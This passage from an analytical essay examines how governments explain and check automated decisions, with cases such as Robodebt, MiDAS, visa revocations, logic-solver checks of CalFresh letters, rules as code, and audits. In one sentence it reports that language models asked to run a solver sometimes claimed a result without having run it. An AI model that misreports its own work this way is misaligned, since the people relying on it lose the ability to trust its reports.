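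*Beyond Transparency*, by the Oxford scholar Zeynep Pamuk, refers to reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The students received no evidence or grounds, and the government did not explain how it was using AI. It first cited a 1952 immigration statute, and later only a check of criminal records.

In January 2026, the State Department reported that it had revoked 8,000 student visas during 2025, out of more than 100,000 visas of all kinds. It attributed most of the student revocations to encounters with law enforcement, according to AIP, an American physics organisation that follows science policy. The total doesn't show how many cases began with an AI search of social media and how many with a simple match in a criminal database. Without that breakdown, it would be wrong to describe all 8,000 people as victims of an AI system, and nobody outside the government can calculate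 an error rate.

If a student learned from an explanation that the department would have left her visa alone had she not shared a particular post, she would have evidence that it had acted on her speech. She could also point out that someone else had written the post, or that the software had misread it. But other students would learn which opinions to keep to themselves. Pamuk makes a similar objection to counterfactual explanations in general, that they help people get the result they want but give the state more power over how they live.

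Pamuk would instead require the government to justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand and by standards set through politics. That would force a debate about whether the department should search students' posts for political opinions at all. But a student whom the software had confused with someone else would still need the evidence in her own case.

An explanation helps a person contest a visa revocation only if some body can review the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* describes the executive's discretion over visas as broad. In August 2026, a federal court dismissed a challenge by two Canadian investors who said that the State Department had revoked their visas as part of a policy of checking names against a criminal database. LAW.co's *Patel v. Rubio* (2026) summarises the court as ruling that the statute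 bars judicial review of a revocation except in proceedings to remove someone from the country. Under that ruling, a person who is already abroad could not challenge a revocation in court, even with a complete and accurate explanation of it.

Other plaintiffs have challenged the law itself. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), they argued that the provisions on revocation and deportation violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fifth, which guarantees due process. The court refused to dismiss those claims at the outset for lack of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a sufficient stake in the case.

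### Which objections the cases support

| System | Requirement broken, or allegedly broken | Official approval | What exposed the fault | Would an explanation have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Benefits depend on actual fortnightly income | Usually none | Complaints, tribunals and court cases | Yes, if it had listed the assumed income |
| MiDAS | Due process | None | Audits, appeals and a state review | Perhaps, if it had listed the records used |
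| Smart Check | The city's own standard of fairness | An employee examined flagged cases | Tests and a live pilot | No |
| Rotterdam's model | Equal treatment | Officials investigated flagged people | Journalists | Yes |
| IPIC | Data protection law (alleged) | An official accepts or rejects | Freedom of information requests | No |
| Catch and Revoke | Free speech and due process (alleged) | Not disclosed | Press reports and lawsuits | Possibly, but students received none |

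Smart Check is the best evidence for the objection that describing a model doesn't show whether its decisions meet the rules. The city had a readable model and still needed to count results by group. Robodebt also supports this objection, because lawyers, officials and an Ombudsman all knew how the calculation worked. They disagreed about, or concealed, whether the law allowed it.

The evidence about human readers is weaker. IPIC's interface makes it easier for officials to agree than to disagree, but nobody has published a measurement of its effect on them. Ms H's case shows only that a reviewer can make a mistake. The experiments on deference are better evidence than either.

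MiDAS and Robodebt made too many decisions for anyone to have read an explanation of each one, but that was not why they lasted so long. Carefully rechecking a few dozen decisions would have exposed MiDAS, and the Australian government had legal advice about income averaging before it sent the first Robodebt letter. The two cases suggest that agencies under pressure to save money may not look for errors, or may ignore the ones they find. They give little support to the claim that large systems are too big to oversee.

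Several cases suggest that explanations can be useful. Truthful reasons could have revealed unfair factors in Rotterdam and in the childcare benefits model, and given claimants in Michigan and Australia something specific to dispute. EIN describes an older British tool that rated visa applications red, amber or green partly by nationality. A list of its factors was enough to raise the question of discrimination.

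However, the missing information was often an ordinary statement of facts and grounds, such as the income DHS had assumed or the conduct that Michigan considered fraudulent. The duty to give reasons already covers much of this. None of the accounts describes an agency sending people SHAP charts or counterfactuals, so the cases are only indirect evidence of how well those methods would work.

### What exposed failures cannot show

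These systems are well documented because they failed or because someone accused them of failing, so they can't show how often government systems go wrong or how often explanations prevent it. Suppose 50 agencies provide good explanations and two of them have a scandal, while another 50 provide none and ten of them have a scandal. Explanations may have prevented eight scandals. But someone who studied only the twelve scandals that happened would find two that occurred despite good explanations and would miss any that explanations had prevented.

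Successful explanations usually go unrecorded because the corrections they prompt are routine and don't lead to a royal commission. For example, an engineer sees that a model relies on a faulty field and removes it before launch, or a claimant reads that the agency has the wrong address for her and corrects it by phone. Smart Check is unusual because the city stopped it at the pilot stage and then released the evidence, so outsiders can study a problem that an agency caught fairly early.

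Some failures leave little record. Many Australians probably paid debts they didn't owe and never complained, and systems that nobody has investigated may be making similar mistakes now. The known cases come mainly from places where journalists can obtain documents and claimants can find lawyers, so they are a poor guide to governments that release less information.

It is also easy to overestimate what an explanation would have achieved, because an agency that wants to discourage challenges is likely to send a worse explanation than one a critic designs later. Now that an inquiry has identified averaging as the problem in Robodebt, critics can imagine a letter that would have made it obvious. But the officials who would have written that letter in 2016 had already decided to leave the compliance team's telephone number out of the first letter, to push people online.

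A single case can still disprove a general claim. Robodebt shows that a calculation anyone could follow can be unlawful, and Smart Check shows that a model designed to be explainable and tested for bias can still treat groups unequally. To learn how often explanations help, governments would have to record small corrections as well as scandals. They could start by asking everyone who wins an appeal which part of the decision letter, if any, alerted them to the mistake.

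## Other ways to show that a decision met the rules

The people harmed by Robodebt and MiDAS mostly lacked an ordinary statement of the facts and grounds for the decision. Even if every agency sent one, somebody would still have to check that the facts are true, that the law recognises the grounds, and that the grounds support the outcome. Some methods do part of this checking without explaining a model. They differ in what they can show about a decision, who can use them, and how many decisions they can cover.

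### Checking stated reasons with a logic solver

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that tests the reasons in a benefit letter against the law. They tried it on California's CalFresh programme. The system works in four steps:

1. Encode the law. A language model (OpenAI's o1) turns each provision of the CalFresh regulations into a logical rule, which the system stores with its citation. Section 63-409.111 becomes "if gross income is greater than the limit for the household's size, the applicant is not eligible".
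2. Encode the letter. The same language model turns the county's stated reason into a rule, using the same list of legal terms.
3. Add the facts. The system takes details such as income and household size from the case record.
4. Run a solver, a program that looks for a way to make a set of statements true at the same time. If it finds one, the letter passes. If there is none, the solver lists the rules that conflict.

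In the paper's worked example, a man living alone in San Diego County received notice by letter in June 2020 that his benefits would stop. He earned $12 an hour for 14 hours a week, which the county converted to $728.11 a month, and he received $1,950.30 a month in unemployment benefit. His total income of $2,678.41 exceeded the limit of $2,082 that the researchers encoded, and the letter gave excess income as the reason. The rule, the facts and the outcome "not eligible" can all be true together, so the letter passes the check. The researchers then changed only the outcome, to "eligible". The rule and the facts now contradict the outcome, so the letter fails, and the solver identifies section 63-409.111 as the source of the conflict.

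They did the same with 50 real hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The originals and their reversed copies made 100 test instances. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 0.977 for the system, but its figures for the five categories average 0.98, or 98 correct answers. Both mistakes were in student cases.

The system was less accurate at identifying which provision a failing letter had violated. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses the right provision or adds wrong ones. The scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. For comparison, a system that always named three provisions, one of them right, would score 0.5.

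The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the researchers' failing cases contained errors that counties rarely make, such as telling people that they qualify because their income is too high. In real letters, counties are more likely to cite last year's income limit, count a lodger as a member of the household or overlook an exemption. California's registry records how each hearing ended, so a harder test could use letters that judges had rejected.

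### Consistency and proof

Passing the solver's test shows only that the letter does not contradict the law. If a county refused Applicant A, whose $1,900 income is within the limit, the solver could pass the refusal because the encoded rule covers only people above the limit. To catch the mistake, the system would also need a rule that people within the limits are eligible, or would have to treat the letter as a claim that A's income is over the limit.

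A stricter check would apply the researchers' reversal to every refusal. If the applicant cannot be eligible under the law and the facts, the refusal follows from them.

| Applicant | Income | Can "not eligible" be true? | Can "eligible" be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,900 | Yes | Yes | The rule does not justify refusing her |
| B | $2,300 | Yes | No | The rule requires the agency to refuse him |

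This check has to leave out the agency's own stated reason. Otherwise an agency that wrote "we refuse anyone with two or more earlier claims" would be using its own rule to justify the refusal. The system would also need to confirm separately that the law recognises the ground given in the letter, because B's refusal follows from his income even if his letter mentions only his earlier claims.

Even a proof depends on the facts given to the solver. When A's employer reports a payment twice, so that her file shows $2,190, the solver proves that the agency must refuse her. The San Diego man accepted the county's figures but told the hearing that his unemployment benefit might end that month. The regulations count only income that the county and the recipient can reasonably anticipate. Deciding what to anticipate takes judgment, but the solver was just given the total.

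The limit was also uncertain. According to the hearing decision, which the paper reprints, the standard limit for one person was $1,354, and $2,082 applied only to households with a status called modified categorical eligibility. The county used $1,354 in its calculation, while the researchers encoded $2,082. The man was over both limits, but someone with A's $1,900 would be over only the lower one. The correct answer for her would depend on whether she had that status, which the encoded rule does not mention.

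Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that the system can't fully encode discretionary standards, and that a failed check shows only that the justification is bad, since the decision may still be correct. Within those limits, the system could be very useful. An agency could check every letter before posting it, whether a model, a simple program or an official made the decision. A legal charity could check its clients' letters in the same way.

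### When a language model encodes the law

A solver applies whatever rules it receives, so an error in translating the law affects every letter it checks. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested such translation on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Five language models translated each clause and a statement about it into logic. A solver then determined whether the statement followed from the clause, contradicted it, or did neither. The solver's answers were right between 42.1% and 74.5% of the time, depending on the language model. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 48% of the time.

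Wang and colleagues call translation the main bottleneck, partly because legal writing leaves many assumptions unstated. For example, one clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Most readers would infer that the recipient may not use it for purposes outside the agreement, but this follows logically only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Someone has to decide which assumptions to add, and two annotators working on the same examples agreed on only 81% of their labels.

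These figures suggest that a lawyer should check each encoded rule before anyone relies on it. They can't be used to predict how often a benefits agency would get a rule wrong, because contract clauses are harder to encode than an income limit and newer language models may do better. The agency should also run the solver itself, because when the researchers asked language models to run it, the models sometimes reported a result without having done so.

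Encoding rules is worth this trouble because they stay the same until someone changes them. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) found in *Confidently Wrong* that GPT-5.4's score on a set of insurance questions rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, with no change in the model's name or version. An agency relying on the March test would not have known that its system had changed. The researchers work for Aethis, a company that is deploying a rule-based alternative. Its engine is guaranteed to follow the encoded rules exactly, but that doesn't help if the encoding misstates the statute.

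### Rules written as code

Governments can also write an official program alongside the law instead of leaving each agency to translate the law into code later. This practice is called rules as code. An early precedent is a 1986 project that turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes its use in New Zealand, Denmark, France and the Australian state of New South Wales, mostly in pilots and for precise rules such as benefit eligibility and tax. France's public finance administration has written parts of its tax law in Catala, a language that places each piece of code beside the legal text it implements, so lawyers can compare the two.

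With published code, A could enter $1,900, get the answer "eligible", and show a tribunal that the official program's result contradicts her letter. No explanation of the agency's model lets her do this. An auditor could run the same program on every file and list all the refusals that differ from its results.

Code can also return the legal source of its answer and stop when the rules don't give one. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, designed for police forces that want to share data. If no rule applies, the system asks the user for the missing information most likely to settle the question. If the rules contradict each other, it records the conflict for an expert. In the case of the mother who missed an appointment, a benefits program could similarly refer the decision to an official.

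An official program can misstate the law, and a test can miss the mistake if the same person wrote both the program and the expected answers. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing a program's results with what companies had reported. The program determined whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. Its results agreed with 89.1% of 10,901 annual company disclosures.

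Much depended on provisions outside the main text of the law. A transitional clause let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. Adding this clause and a rule that companies can use a grace period only once raised agreement for 2015–2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%. In a sample of 60 of the remaining disagreements, about 32% appeared to result from ownership tests the program omitted, and 27% from grace periods companies had used before the data began. A program can therefore give wrong answers because it lacks facts, even when its author has read the law correctly.

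Bae also tested a disputed reading of the transitional clause. The two readings gave different results for 189 disclosures, and 130 of those disclosures supported the reading used in the program. This is evidence of how companies understood the clause, but only a court can settle what it means. Treating practice as the standard is dangerous, as Robodebt shows, because its program matched the department's practice perfectly and both were unlawful.

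### Errors in the answer key

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examines nine public tests of how well AI systems apply written rules. Some of the tests' reference answers come from programs that encode the rules. One program calculates American income tax. Taxpayers must subtract one amount from another on the tax form and enter zero if the result is negative, but the program left out the second step. In one case, this turned a bill of $703 into a refund of $387. Correcting the omission changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

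Another program reached the right total through two errors. The law allowed $2,000 each for a taxpayer, Alice, and her dependent father, Bob. The program counted Bob twice and left Alice out, so its total was still $4,000. Anyone who compared only the final amounts would have approved the program, which would then have given the wrong total for a taxpayer with no dependents. A third program was meant to check whether a stated tax bill was correct. It accepted the right amount, but it would also have accepted two wrong amounts for the same person.

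The software that marks the answers can be faulty too. In one test it deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. After Xiao and Cai fixed this and a separate fault with answers of zero, the number of accepted answers from each of three AI models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, although the answers had not changed.

The researchers chose which tests and cases to examine, so their findings don't show how common such errors are, and none of the programs decided real claims. But the mistakes are ordinary ones that a benefits agency could make. Running the same program twice would not reveal them, so an agency would need people to work out some cases from the statute without seeing the program, then compare their intermediate steps and totals with the program's.

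### Records made at the time of the decision

A program or a solver can show what the outcome should have been, but to find out how the agency reached its decision, a court needs a record made at the time. *Record Sufficiency* proposes ten questions that such a record should answer. They are meant for matters that an agreed rule can't settle mechanically, such as a suspicion of fraud. The table applies them to the claimant whose payments stopped after she scored 0.87.

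| Question | What a truthful record might contain |
|---|---|
| What was the claim, and who made it? | The fraud model flagged her file as possible fraud |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | A risk score cannot establish fraud, and nobody had interviewed her |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Her address history, bank details and earnings record |
| Who or what decided? | The system stopped the payments, and no official opened her file |
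| Under which rule, and how was it applied? | A regulation allows suspension on reasonable suspicion, and the system treated any score above the threshold as suspicion |
| What was the result, and how long does it last? | Payments stop from 3 March until an investigation ends |
| What does the result not establish? | That she committed fraud |
| What must stay true for it to stand? | Her address history is correct |
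| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, with the saved inputs and version of the model |
| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | At a tribunal, if the facts are wrong or the suspicion is unreasonable |

With this record, her lawyer could make two arguments that the bar chart didn't support: that a score alone is not reasonable suspicion, and that nobody considered her circumstances. The record would help even though it doesn't show that the agency was right. In one of the paper's invented examples, a system flags a change to a clinical trial under a rule that covers only changes made after the trial began. The record includes both dates, so a reader can see that the change was made before the trial began and that the system misapplied the rule.

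Whoever writes a record may lie in it. In another invented example, a record reports a split decision as unanimous and still passes all four of the paper's automatic checks. Similarly, the claimant's agency could write that a caseworker had reviewed her file when none had. A log of who opened the file could expose the lie, but only if someone outside the deciding team controlled the log.

Software can produce millions of records cheaply, but records made this way tend to contain little information. The paper examines 25 statements from an EU database in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting posts or accounts. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". A benefits agency would need people to read a sample of its records, because an automatic check for blank fields would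 accept that entry.

### Rights to evidence

A right to evidence would let claimants check a decision themselves instead of relying on records the agency wrote. *Beyond Explanation* proposes that people affected by a decision should be able to verify the data the system used, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test whether different inputs would change the result.

Of the 168 legal cases examined in the paper, 120 had ended. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 93% of the time (101 of 109 cases), while those who obtained none won 9% of the time (1 of 11). Among people with evidence, the quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference to whether they won. All four people who had detailed explanations but no access to evidence lost.

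These figures cannot show how far having evidence improves a person's chances. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a case already looks strong. One researcher classified all the cases and, in borderline ones, counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People who can make such claims probably have stronger cases anyway. The paper treats the link as a sign of where challenges fail and does not claim that access causes success.

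Under the proposal, a person would have 30 days to request access and could then run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that decided her case. For example, a rejected job applicant might find that changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score from 0.42 to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60. That would entitle her to an appeal, at which the employer would have to justify the difference. For fraud detection, a licensed representative would run the tests, so that fraudsters could not use them to learn how to avoid being caught.

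Verification would help A after the double payment, but comparison is less reliable. If A compared her case with others decided by the original model, she would find that the agency had paid people with her income who had made fewer claims. B would find the same about people with his income, but the agency should have refused them too, so their payments do not entitle him to benefits.

An agency could handle the tests at scale, since most people would not ask for them. About 4% of American credit users dispute their records each year, according to the paper. At that rate, 5 million decisions would lead to 200,000 requests, most of which software could answer. But a person who is ill, or who doesn't suspect a mistake, may never make a request. The paper proposes publicly funded testing services and a standard set of tests that runs on request. These would reduce the problem but still leave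 out people who never ask.

### Outcome audits

An outcome audit needs no action from the people affected, and it can reveal a pattern that no individual could see. *Beyond Explanation* gives the example of iTutorGroup, a company whose hiring software filtered out applicants over 55. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law found this by examining results across many applicants, whereas a rejected applicant with only her own letter would have had little evidence of it. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

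The errors an audit can find depend on what it compares. Suppose half of all food assistance applicants earn $1,900 like A, and half earn $2,300 like B. The original model ignores income and refuses half of each group, so it refuses 50% of applicants, which is exactly the share who are ineligible. If earlier claims are equally common among men and women, it also refuses both at the same rate. An audit of refusal rates would find nothing wrong, although the model decides half of all cases incorrectly. An audit that rechecks a sample against payslips, as SNAP's quality control does, would quickly find the errors.

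Even when an audit finds a difference between groups, it may not help an individual applicant. The model in the earlier example, which refused people who had both moved recently and made several claims, refused 400 of every 1,000 foreign applicants and 100 of every 1,000 citizens. If the two groups are equally eligible, that is 300 more refusals for every 1,000 foreign applicants than there would be at the citizens' rate. The audit can't show which of the 400 refusals these are, and it doesn't help an eligible citizen among the 100 refused.

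Broader audits examine a system's results and how the agency built and runs it. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes a scorecard with 56 criteria covering a system's data, model, code and wider use. Even a good score would not show that the decision in A's case met the rules.

Since the methods miss different faults, an agency could use one to cover another's gaps.

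| Fault | What could find it | What could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The letter cites a ground that the law does not recognise | A solver that checks the ground against the encoded law | An audit of refusal rates |
| The agency's program sets the income limit at $1,800 | An independently written program, run on the same files | A solver that uses the agency's limit |
| An employer reported a payment twice | The applicant, if she can see her file | Any program that takes the recorded income as given |
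| Recent moves stand in for nationality | An audit that compares groups | The record of a single decision |
| The agency falsely reports that an official reviewed the file | An access log that the deciding team does not control | Automatic checks of the decision record |

### Where explanations still help

Explanations are still useful for finding faults that another method can then confirm. Gursoy and Kakadiaris note that explanations make it easier to identify and correct mistakes. An audit might find that a model refuses 40% of foreign applicants and 10% of citizens, but not show why. If feature importance charts for the refused applicants pointed to recent moves, an engineer could give everyone the same value for that input and run the model again. If the two refusal rates became equal, she would know which input to remove or defend.

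A single suspicious chart, such as one showing that income had no weight, can also justify an investigation. An auditor doesn't have to prove a breach before asking the agency for its legal basis.

Charts can help an auditor decide which cases to examine when she can't recheck them all. Suppose she has time for 300 of a million refusals. She could draw 200 at random and 100 from those in which the chart's largest factor is one that no regulation mentions. If 6 of the random cases and 20 of the selected ones are wrong, the error rates are 3% and 20%, so she can next examine more cases like the selected ones. The charts needn't be right every time, because she checks each case against the payslips, and a misleading chart wastes only a few hours. She still needs the random cases because the charts can't reveal some errors, such as an employer reporting someone's pay twice.
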